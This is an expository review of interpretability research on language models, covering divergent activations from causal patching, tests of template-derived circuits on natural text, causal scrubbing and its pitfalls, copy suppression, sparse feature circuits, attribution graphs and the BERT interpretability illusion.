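Learned directions are only one source of unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the model's natural distribution. They show that swapping individual coordinates between natural activations will usually produce some divergent ones. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

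Grant and colleagues then measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three common methods, all applied to language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is a version of distributed alignment search. For all three methods, the altered activations diverged more than the natural comparison sets did. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong, because divergence can be harmless.

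An unnatural activation is harmless for most purposes if the unnatural part doesn't affect the later layers. It can also be harmless when it breaks the usual relationship between two features that normally vary together. Suppose the later layers depend only on whether a certain value is positive, and this value tends to be large in long sentences. A patch might put a small positive value into a long sentence. This combination may never occur naturally, but the output is still correct because the value is positive.

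Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into class A or class B, with two natural activations for each class. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B activations makes the network classify both as A, so the intervention appears to work perfectly. Both cases count equally toward the success rate, but only one works through a hidden unit that also responds to natural A inputs. In the other, the only active unit is one that no natural input of either class activates.

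A patch can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A as intended while a context signal is below 0.75. Above that value, the network switches to a third class, C. Without the patch, it would never produce C with a signal below 1. An experiment that tested only weak context signals would miss this effect.

Grant and colleagues propose penalising divergence during the search for what to patch. For each patch, they average the natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of values, then penalise the distance between the patched activation and this average. On a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007,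 with accuracy above 99% in both cases, and the learned directions transferred better to classes not used in the search. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable method for telling them apart.

### Close pairs and further checks

Most of the patches in earlier sections are less exposed to this problem than learned directions are. Wang and colleagues patched whole attention heads, so each head's new output was one the model had produced on the other prompt. In the two-coordinate example, patching the whole activation gives (1, 0), which is natural, and correctly shows that the component has no effect.

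The combination of components may still be unnatural. After the S-Inhibition patch, four heads encode Mary as the repeated name, while other components still encode John. Closely matched prompts should limit such conflicts, because the two runs differ in little else. This is a reason to prefer controlled pairs even if one cares only about natural text. Grant and colleagues didn't compare closely matched pairs with loosely matched ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

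Controlled prompts also make it easier to find out what a natural activation would look like. Suppose a patch into the John-and-Mary prompt is meant to make the later layers treat the second name as the repeated one. The researcher can write a prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that her name is the repeated one, and compare the patched activations with those the model produces on that prompt. A corpus may not contain a suitable sentence. Grant and colleagues had this problem with their Llama-based model and generated new inputs because the existing dataset contained few with the required combinations of values.

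Other checks work equally well for templates and natural text. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend several:

- An edit that should change nothing, to see whether the procedure itself disturbs the output.
- An unrelated edit of the same size, to see whether any change that large would have had the effect.
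- Replacement values that occur naturally, instead of extreme ones.
- Measurements of behaviour that the edit was not supposed to affect.

For a learned direction, the researcher should also patch the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did, and check which earlier components write to the direction on unpatched runs. If patching the whole component has no effect and no earlier component writes to the direction on those runs, the direction is probably dormant.

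Passing these checks doesn't rule out effects that appear only in particular contexts, and nobody can test every context. Rerunning the patch on varied natural passages may expose unexpected changes in behaviour, even if the direction was found on a template. Unpatched runs on the same passages also show a wider range of the model's normal activations.

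## Testing template results on natural text

An unedited passage has no counterfactual partner and often no single right next word, so a researcher who tests a template result on natural text still has to construct or select something. Four studies left different parts of the input natural:

| Template result | What was natural | What the researchers constructed or chose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement circuit | The openings of 80 Wikipedia sentences | A partner for each opening, and the tense of some verbs |
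| Belief tracking | Stories from an existing benchmark | The pairing of the stories and, in one experiment, the question |
| Induction heads | Whole passages of web text | The positions at which to measure the effect |
| Binding in long lists | Nothing, strictly speaking | Both the lists and the filler between their items |

In each study, the researchers tested their own finding, so outright failures are probably rarer here than in the field as a whole. The models are also small by current standards. The largest in these four tests is Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and none is a frontier model.

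### Corpus sentences with a hand-made partner

Yao and colleagues found their agreement circuit in pythia-1b with a single template, which produces sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors". The template's 16 subject nouns all name people by role, such as "pilot" and "senator". Ten of the circuit's 18 neurons work at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns but hardly at all to singular ones. The attention head carries this information to the last token before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs.

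For the test on natural text, the researchers used the 80 WikiText sentences described earlier, each cut off at the verb. Half have a plural subject and half a singular one, and the hand-made partners reverse this:

| From WikiText | Hand-made partner |
|---|---|
| The walls of the nave are | The wall of the nave is |
| The symptoms of AML are | The symptom of AML is |
| The budget of the film is | The budgets of the film are |
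| The tail behind the stings has | The tails behind the stings have |

The researchers chose only subjects that are a single token in both the singular and the plural, so the two openings line up token for token. This makes patching as easy as on the template. They replaced activations at the subject and at the last token, however many words came between them.

The circuit did nearly as well on these sentences as on the template where they found it:

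| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template ("The guard near the doctors") | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |

On the WikiText openings, the log probability of the right verb exceeds that of the wrong verb by an average of 4.29. Ablating the circuit lowers this difference to about 1.2 (a necessity of 73%). Patching the circuit from the partner lowers it to about −2.3 (a sufficiency of 82%), so the model on average prefers the wrong verb. The WikiText scores fall within the range of the template scores. The largest drop is on the two-word opening "The guard", which is as artificial as the original template, so sentence structure seems to matter more here than whether a researcher wrote the sentence.

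Yao and colleagues also found similar effects on the template and WikiText outside the circuit. Ablating the first layer's MLP at the subject raised the model's loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats on the template and 0.83 on WikiText, enough to cut the verb's typical probability to less than half its original value. Ablating the MLP in layer 5 had almost no effect on either. Yao and colleagues suggest that the first MLP may create the information about number and that the circuit only carries it to the verb.

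The natural sample has a much more varied vocabulary than the template, and hardly any of its subjects are people. Between 2 and 13 words separate the subject from the verb. But all 80 openings start with "The" and then the subject noun, so the sample has no questions, no subjects in the middle of a sentence and no pronoun subjects. In 62 of the openings, the word after the subject noun is "of". The researchers could make clean partners partly because they chose sentences similar in structure to the template.

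Even so, some of the partners are odd. One makes "The island of Hispaniola" plural, although Haiti and the Dominican Republic share a single island. Another describes several songs as "a cheery little tune". In such cases, the patch inserts activations from slightly unnatural text into a run on natural text. The model's preference for the matching verb is 4.29 on the corpus openings but only 3.75 on the partners. Odd wording may explain some of this difference, though the researchers didn't test that.

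#### The adverb failure

The clearest failure came when Yao and colleagues changed the template by inserting an adverb just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The circuit's sufficiency fell to 42%. The model still scored the correct verb 3.70 higher than the wrong one, a slightly larger margin than without the adverb. Patching the circuit reduced this margin to 0.56 but did not reverse it. Much of the information about the subject's number must therefore reach the verb by a route outside the circuit.

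Their other changes had little effect:

| Change to the template | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the second noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Introductory word or phrase | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Introductory place | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
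| Two adjectives before the second noun | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The extra distance between the subject and the verb can't explain the failure on its own, because two adjectives add more distance than one adverb. A shift in the subject's position can't explain it either, because an introductory phrase shifts the subject and an adverb doesn't. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last token may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. After an adverb, the model may use other neurons to choose the verb. They propose checking this by keeping the earlier part of the circuit fixed and searching for the neurons that matter at the adverb.

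Yao and colleagues also patched the circuit's activations from one template into another, and the results fit this explanation. Activations from sentences with a relative clause had a sufficiency of 95% to 97% in the original template, but those from the two-word opening "The guard" reached only 59%. In that opening the last token is the subject itself, so the neurons at the last token are again in an unusual situation. The researchers patched only between templates. Patching from a template sentence into a WikiText sentence would be a stronger test of whether the two share a mechanism than finding similar scores on each.

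The WikiText test could not have revealed the adverb failure, because none of the 80 openings has an adverb such as "often" before the verb. This is partly because English normally puts such adverbs after "is" and "are". But "The leaders of the Coalition often have" is an ordinary opening, and a broader sample would include some like it. The score of 82% therefore applies to corpus sentences in which the verb directly follows the noun phrase. The circuit has not been tested on natural sentences with adverbs before the verb.

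### Pairs from an existing benchmark

Prakash and colleagues tested their belief-tracking result on a different kind of text. In CausalToM, their template stories about drinks and containers, they had found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct first retrieves a pointer to the right answer and then the answer itself. They looked for the same steps in BigToM, a set of stories generated by a language model to test other models' reasoning about beliefs. These stories are natural only in the sense that they existed before the experiment.

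Each pair in the main experiment consists of two completely different stories. In one pair, the original story has two possible answers, "oat milk" and "almond milk", in that order, and the second is correct. The correct answer to the counterfactual story is "thrilling plot", the first of its two possibilities. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the run on the counterfactual story into the run on the original. The model should then output "oat milk" if the vector holds a pointer to the first possibility, or "thrilling plot" if it holds the answer itself.

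Both results occurred, in the same order as in the template stories and at similar depths in the 80-layer model:

| What the patch carries | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the answer, at the last token | Layers 34–52 | Layers 33–51 |
| The answer itself, at the last token | After layer 56 | After layer 59 |
| Who can see whom, at the sentence that states it | Layers 10–23 | Up to layer 17 |
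| Who can see whom, at the question | After layer 31 | After layer 26 |

The first two rows are good evidence because "oat milk", like "beer" in the coffee story, isn't the right answer to either story. The pointer seems to represent something abstract, such as "the first of the two", which has the same effect in a story about milk as in one about beer. A chance match at almost the same layers would be surprising.

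In the last two rows, the layers match less closely, but the pattern is the same. The researchers patched between stories in which a character does and doesn't know about a change, and checked whether the model switched to the other possible answer. Patching only the sentence about what the character sees worked in the early layers, and patching only the question worked in the later ones. In the layers between, neither patch was enough alone, but patching both places worked at every layer. The same thing happened in CausalToM, where the researchers attributed it to two copies of a marker that have to match.

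Another experiment required editing a story. The researchers replaced its question with one from a different story, so that it asked about a character who doesn't appear. The model answered "unknown". They then took the vector at the character's name from a run on the other, unedited story, where the character does appear, and inserted it into the run on the edited story. With the vector inserted at layers 9 to 28, the model gave one of the edited story's possible answers. The vector apparently encodes where the character in the question comes in the order of appearance, and the model can use this to find an answer even though the name is wrong.

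#### What they couldn't repeat

Prakash and colleagues write that they could not replicate every CausalToM experiment because BigToM lacks the structure that causal analysis needs. They call the results preliminary. Among the experiments they report only for CausalToM are those that show how the model connects each character and container with a drink while it processes the story:

- **Swapping the order of the sentences.** The counterfactual tells the same story with its two main sentences in reverse order. The researchers exchanged the vectors at the two drinks, and at layers 33 to 38 the model named the other drink. These vectors therefore hold information about which character and container each drink belongs to.
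- **Swapping the characters and containers.** The researchers exchanged the vectors at the characters and containers but kept those at the drinks fixed. The model again named the other drink, this time at layers 20 to 34.
- **Separating the parts.** One further experiment changed only the characters' order markers in the story. Another changed the markers of both characters and containers there but kept the character's marker in the question fixed. A third changed the container's marker in the question.

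These experiments would be hard to repeat on BigToM. The first requires a story whose events can happen in either order, and in many BigToM stories one event leads to the next. The BigToM results therefore support the last steps of the proposed algorithm, where the model retrieves the answer, much better than the earlier steps that prepare for it. They also cover only one of the three models that the researchers studied on CausalToM.

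The claims about the algorithm and its rough location carry over, but the claim about particular directions does not. The patches in the table replaced the whole vector, but Prakash and colleagues also searched for the smaller set of directions that holds each kind of information. These directions differed substantially between the two datasets, even for the pointer at the last token, which has the same role in both.

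This has at least two possible explanations. The model may represent the pointer differently in different kinds of text. Or each search may have found one of several sets of directions that would all work, just as repeated searches on the copying task returned different but interchangeable circuits. To find out which, a researcher could patch BigToM runs along the directions found on CausalToM. If that produced "oat milk" nearly as often as before, the difference between the directions would matter little. Prakash and colleagues leave the question to future work. Until someone answers it, a tool that relies on the CausalToM directions, such as one that monitors what a model takes a character to believe, would need separate testing on other stories.

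### Ablation at selected places in a corpus

Ablation doesn't need a counterfactual text. A researcher can remove some attention heads while the model processes an ordinary passage and measure how much worse it predicts the actual next token. The hard part is finding places in the passage where the behaviour under study should occur.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested synthetic results on natural text for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If the tokens A B appeared earlier and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's score as the next token. Xu first searched for such heads on 2,000 synthetic 256-token sequences. Each contains a random pair A B surrounded by filler and ends with a second A, so the model should predict B.

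A head counted as an induction head if, at the final A, it attended to B at least 50 times as much as it would if it spread its attention evenly. With 256 tokens, even attention gives each position about 0.4%, so the threshold is roughly 20% of the head's attention. Xu then set the outputs of these heads to zero. As a control, Xu did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers:

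| Model | Heads ablated | Accuracy before | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Ablating its four induction heads reduced its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, to zero, but ablating four random heads also reduced it by 3.5 points, a ratio of only 1.4. Xu attributes the small difference to other heads in those layers that also contribute to induction.

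The low starting accuracy is a bigger problem. The intact models predict B in at most 4.8% of the sequences, and OLMo 1B does so in only 1%, or 20 of 2,000. These rates are far above chance for a random token, but the earlier argument for controlled prompts assumed that the model normally gives the right answer. The synthetic test therefore does not show whether the heads matter in text that the models handle well, which makes the test on natural text more valuable.

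For the test on natural text, Xu used OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and kept only the positions where the true next token had already occurred in the passage. At these positions, ablating OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads, and its effect on the correct token's score was 13.5 times as large. In Pythia 410M, ablating the induction heads from the synthetic test also made predictions worse at such positions, though Xu gives no figure.

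So the four heads matter on web text, and they stand out from their neighbours more clearly there than on the synthetic sequences. Xu concludes that they are the circuit that performs induction on real text. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because of problems with both the positions and the control.

The rule for choosing positions is looser than the definition of induction. Suppose an article introduces someone called Ada Brown. When "Ada" occurs again and the next word is "Brown", an induction head can help, because the same pair occurred before. If the article later says that a colleague thanked Brown, "Brown" has occurred before, but never after "thanked". Both positions satisfy the rule, as do many where the next word is "the", which the model can often predict from grammar alone. The measured effect is an average over all these positions, and some of it may come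 from a more general tendency to repeat words from the passage.

A stricter filter would keep only positions where the current and next tokens had already occurred as a pair. Comparing these with the remaining positions would show how much of the effect is due to induction in the narrow sense. Ablating the same heads at positions where the next token is new to the passage would also be useful, since a large effect there would suggest that the heads help predict text in general.

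The figure of 7.5 is hard to interpret because Xu reports only the ratio. A drop of 30 points against 4 would give the same ratio as a drop of 0.75 against 0.1. The denominator, which is the drop in the control, also comes from a single random choice of heads, and results can vary widely with that choice. Xu repeated a similar control eight more times on the synthetic sequences, with larger sets of heads. OLMoE's accuracy after a random ablation ranged from 3.85% to 15.60%. Pythia 1B's ranged from 0.65% to 36.05% across all nine choices, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. Xu could not determine why removing some heads improved accuracy so much, and recommends repeating the control whenever its effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

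The mechanism also involves heads other than these four, at least on the synthetic sequences. When Xu ablated eight OLMoE heads that attend to the previous token, accuracy fell from 4.80% to 0.30%. This fits the usual account of induction, in which previous-token heads first mark B as the token that follows A. Without a similar ablation on web text, the natural-text result concerns only the part of the circuit that does the final lookup.

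In another experiment that Xu reports, a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters was trained on one collection of web text and then on OpenWebText. The same five heads met the threshold for induction at the end of each phase, which suggests that a modest change in training data doesn't move the circuit to other heads. But Xu identified the heads on the synthetic sequences both times, so the experiment provides no evidence about what they do on natural text.

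### Controlled lists inside longer text

A researcher can also keep the task the same and make the surrounding text longer and more varied. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with their lists of 20 groups, in which a model may find an answer by its position, by the word in the question (the lexical mechanism) or through a direct pointer. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences and placed them between the groups, as in "Ann loves ale, this is a known fact, Joe loves jam". They increased the filler in steps up to 500 tokens between neighbouring groups, or about 10,000 tokens in total. Because the lists were unchanged, each mechanism still predicted a different answer after a patch.

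The reported results are for Gemma-2-2b-it on a task about which object is in which box. The balance between the mechanisms remained similar even when filler made the prompt ten times as long. Beyond that, fewer answers matched the lexical mechanism, and slightly more matched the patched position or fell near it.

Position therefore accounted for more of the answers but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, a patched position in the first half of the list had almost no influence on which group the model chose, unless it was the position of the very first group. Positions in the second half still had a clearer effect. In the unpadded lists, the effect had been weak in the middle.

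Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as evidence that their causal model generalises. The set of mechanisms does, since the answers still followed the same kinds of signal, but it is less clear whether the fitted values do. The weights and the width of the bell curve were fitted to lists without filler, and the average similarity score of 0.95 is for those lists. For the padded prompts, the researchers show how often the answers match each mechanism rather than a similarity score. Since the lexical mechanism becomes weaker and the positional signal more diffuse, weights fitted to short prompts should predict the answers less well at 10,000 tokens. Computing the similarity score on padded prompts without refitting the weights would show how much accuracy is lost.

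The change may help explain why language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise the possibility that the word in the question becomes a weaker cue just as position becomes a noisier one, which leaves the model with less reliable information. One could test this by checking whether the model, without patching, errs most often on the groups where both signals are weak.

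The filler makes the prompts longer, but the researchers wrote it to contain nothing the model would need to track. A chapter of a novel would mention other people, drinks and boxes between one group and the next, some of them more than once. Those mentions would probably interfere most with binding, because a pointer to "the second person" could then match many more candidates.

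## Starting the analysis from natural text

In the tests so far, researchers found a mechanism on artificial prompts and then looked for it in other text. They can also start with ordinary text, which saves them from guessing which sentence frame will bring out the behaviour. But without a counterfactual partner for each passage, there is no obvious value to patch in. Researchers have instead used zeros, averages or values from unrelated passages, and one method replaces part of the model. Most of these studies still use constructed inputs at some stage, often to check the result.

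### Resampling what a hypothesis ignores

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation of a model as a claim about what doesn't affect its predictions. If the hypothesis is that an attention head uses only the previous token, the model should predict as well as before when everything else the head receives is replaced with values from an unrelated passage. If the hypothesis is that a component tracks some property, the replacement must share that property but can differ in every other way. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows and measures how much worse the predictions get.

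*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* applies the method to a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, on passages from OpenWebText. Suppose a passage mentions "Dursley" twice, and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs", the two induction heads in the second layer should help it predict "ley". The usual account of how they do so makes three claims:

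- **Searching.** At the second "urs", the induction heads search for a match using only the identity of the current token.
- **Matching.** They find the first "ley" because a previous-token head in the first layer has marked it as following "urs".
- **Copying.** They copy only the identity of the token they find.

The researchers first gave both induction heads activations from unrelated passages. The model's loss, which is lower when it gives the actual next token a higher probability, rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The two heads were therefore worth 0.053 on this text, and each hypothesis gets a score for how much of that it preserves:

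loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

Tested separately, the claim about searching recovered 51%, the claim about matching 79% and the claim about copying 90%. Together they recovered only 35%. The researchers then refined the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 35% |
| The induction heads also use the other first-layer heads, according to where these attend on average | 62% |
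| Searching and matching use the last three tokens | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeats of the current token stay intact | 91% |
| The three heads act as if they attended only to the current token, and the previous-token head's attention is again an average | 86% |
| A simple rule also marks where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 89% |

The hypothesis with the highest score, 91%, is not the best explanation, because it leaves several heads intact without explaining what they do. A hypothesis that left the whole model intact would score 100% and explain nothing. The last two hypotheses score slightly lower but are more specific.

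Some of these details would be hard to find on synthetic sequences. In "I've", this model splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the previous-token head skips both and attends to "I". Xu's synthetic sequences, with one repeated pair among random filler, were not built to show this. They also contained no repeated phrase longer than that pair for the heads to match.

The researchers did make some choices of their own. They found the induction heads by looking at attention patterns on a line written to contain repetitions. They also scored the model only after tokens from a selected list. For these tokens, repetition within a passage generally predicts the next token better than overall word-pair frequencies do. The filter doesn't depend on the actual next token, so it doesn't pick out the places where induction succeeds. But the scores apply to this selection, and they fall when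 the researchers include all tokens.

### Gains and losses that cancel

A false hypothesis can pass this test if the replacements improve some predictions and damage others by the same amount. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example with two bits. The right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same, but the model simply returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it uses only the second. Scrubbing therefore replaces the first bit at random:

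| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Error before scrubbing | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 in both cases, so the hypothesis appears to recover everything, although the error changed on every input.

This model does no better than chance, but the same thing can happen to a better one. In the post's second example, a model adds up a list of numbers, and its total is always 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the model ignores it. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 in half the cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter and raises it to 4 in a quarter. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for random labels.

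Cancellation can occur only if the model makes errors, because otherwise no replacement could improve its predictions. The risk is greater on natural text, where no model predicts every next word, than on templates, where researchers often leave little room for improvement by keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. The induction study reports average scores, which could hide cancellation. Its original loss of 0.160 was low, but still three times the 0.053 difference it tried to explain.

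The post recommends looking at the loss on each example. One reader suggests comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's. Another objects that this would penalise a hypothesis for leaving out random noise that doesn't affect average performance. The first reader replies that a computation that contributes nothing on average on one set of texts may still matter on another. This reply is convincing if the purpose is to find out whether an explanation carries over to other text. Another suggestion from the discussion is to choose the permitted replacements that make the hypothesis look worst, instead of choosing at random.

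### One attention head across a web corpus

In the John-and-Mary circuit, the Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the correct name, which is puzzling if one looks only at those prompts. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, on OpenWebText and found that it has a more general role.

McDougall and colleagues give the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. In the John-and-Mary prompts, the Name Mover Heads copy "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers that name's score in the same way, even though it is the correct answer.

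The researchers first sampled from the 5% of places in the corpus where the head helped the model most. In 80% of the sample, a word from earlier in the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept its response only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next. From each response, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the same token. They then compared the model's predictions with those it makes when the head's direct effect on the output is mean-ablated:

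effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical. The result was 76.9%. This figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, but most of the head's effect on the loss is direct.

Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change. Increases and decreases cancel in the first measure, and this head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. KL divergence is never negative, so differences can't cancel, but changes in the probability of very unlikely words barely affect it. If the actual next word is one of these, the loss can change a lot while the KL divergence hardly changes.

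Many other heads in the last three layers also scored over 50% under the same procedure, though none scored as high as head 10.7. A stricter test kept head 10.7's output intact but recalculated where it attends using only the model's current predictions. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and fitted two extra numbers for each vocabulary item. So they know more about what the head does to a word than about why it attends to that word, and they say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly it will act.

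Constructed inputs provide some of the best evidence that head 10.7's role is general. The head suppresses copying more than any other head in GPT-2 small, both on the John-and-Mary prompts and on repeated sequences of random tokens. It also suppresses copying on web pages, so the behavior is unlikely to be peculiar to one kind of input.

The finding also helps explain why, in earlier work on the template, ablating the Name Mover Heads had little effect. Backup Name Mover Heads are only part of the reason. After the ablation, "Mary" is copied less strongly, so the negative heads lower its score by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later components to head 10.7 and one other negative head.

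### Circuits from clustered text

McDougall and colleagues already had a head to investigate. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also let the corpus determine which behaviours to study. They used Pythia-70M and The Pile, a large corpus of mixed text, in four steps:

1. Keep the positions where the model confidently predicts the actual next token. Depending on the experiment, this means a probability above about 90% or 74%.
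2. Discard positions where the current and next tokens have already occurred as a pair in the passage, which removes simple cases of induction.
3. Group the remaining positions by how similar the model's internal activity is at each one.
4. For each group, find the internal features that contribute most to the correct predictions, along with the connections between them.

The features are dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders. Without a counterfactual passage, the researchers estimate what would happen if they set each feature to zero:

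estimated effect ≈ slope × (0 − current value)

The slope is how quickly the model's loss changes as the feature changes. The method measures it at ten points between the feature's current value and zero, which takes less compute than a separate ablation for each feature. Zero is a more natural value for a feature than for a whole attention head, because most features are inactive on any given text. But removing one feature while leaving related ones active may still produce a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally.

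Token positions also don't line up across passages from a corpus, so the researchers add up each feature's effects over the whole passage before averaging across passages. The resulting circuit shows which features matter, but not at which token positions.

This procedure produced thousands of circuits. In one group, the model continues numbered sequences, for instance by predicting "4" after "3". The circuit combines features that detect the list's repeated format with features that increment numbers in general. In another group, the model predicts "to". One part of its circuit responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another responds to grammatical objects, as in "They asked us to". A researcher who used only one of these phrases as a template might have found only one of these parts.

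Marks and colleagues call it an important open problem to evaluate how well these circuits explain the model. Their faithfulness scores come from subject-verb agreement, with constructed pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on this task. But some of these nodes are error terms, which contain whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and removing those in the residual stream badly damaged performance. The researchers also cut one agreement circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

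When they built circuits from individual neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of the performance. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) suggests a different conclusion, as does Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, which has only 18 neurons and one attention head. However, Yao and colleagues used a larger model and a different score.

### Graphs of a single prompt

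Each attribution graph explains a single output, which avoids the problem of grouping passages. Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that people can interpret more easily. They call the result a "replacement model".

The researchers then run a prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. This makes each feature's influence on later features linear, so they can trace the output back through the features that contributed to it. The graph shows these features and the connections between them. The prompt can be a passage from a corpus or a sentence written for the purpose, and the method doesn't need a second prompt for comparison.

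Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to check it against the original. If the graph shows that a feature supports the answer, suppressing that feature in the original model should make the answer less likely and change later features as the graph predicts. If these effects don't appear, the replacement may be computing the same output in a different way. A successful check confirms the steps tested but not the whole graph. Anthropic says the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output.

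Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out what determines them. In the John-and-Mary task, the S-Inhibition Heads act by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend. A graph with fixed attention could show that "Mary" reaches the output through the Name Mover Heads, but not why those heads attended to "Mary".

For the same reason, each graph describes only one prompt. A different prompt produces different attention patterns and activates different features. To draw conclusions about a kind of text, researchers have to trace many prompts and see what the graphs have in common, as Franco and colleagues did for John-and-Mary prompts with another tracing method. Anthropic made this easier in 2025 by releasing software that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*).

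A reader of Anthropic's summary post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, hoped to see the method tested where there is more outside evidence, for instance in auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. These games would share an advantage of constructed experiments, because the team that hid the flaw would know the right answer.

### One corpus can mislead

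Starting from natural text also means choosing which text to use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much this choice can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave BERT, a language model from 2018, more than 600,000 sentences from four collections and looked for the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most strongly.

The sentences from the question site Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one collection would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

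Other neurons had the same problem. The researchers examined 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, so finding a pattern did not show that a neuron had a special role.

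Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from one collection to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten often have something in common even if the neuron doesn't represent it. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

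Some directions did have a stable relationship to particular words. Within any one collection, 23% to 30% of pairings between a neuron and a common word showed a steady trend, in which the word became more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairings showed a steady trend in all four collections, but this is still far more than expected by chance, which would produce one in 1.7% of pairings in a single collection.

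These experiments involved no interventions, but the problem affects causal studies too. Marks and colleagues interpreted their features partly by reading the passages in The Pile that activate them most. An ablation can show that a feature affects the prediction even if the feature's label is wrong. Marks and colleagues also checked which words each feature makes more or less likely. This provides some protection, because a label such as "song titles" then has to fit the feature's effects as well as its inputs.

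Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that promote one particular next token, responds to the illusion they reported. The prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile, which makes a consistent pattern among them more meaningful. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values only in one kind of text, and it leaves the study of lower activations to future work.

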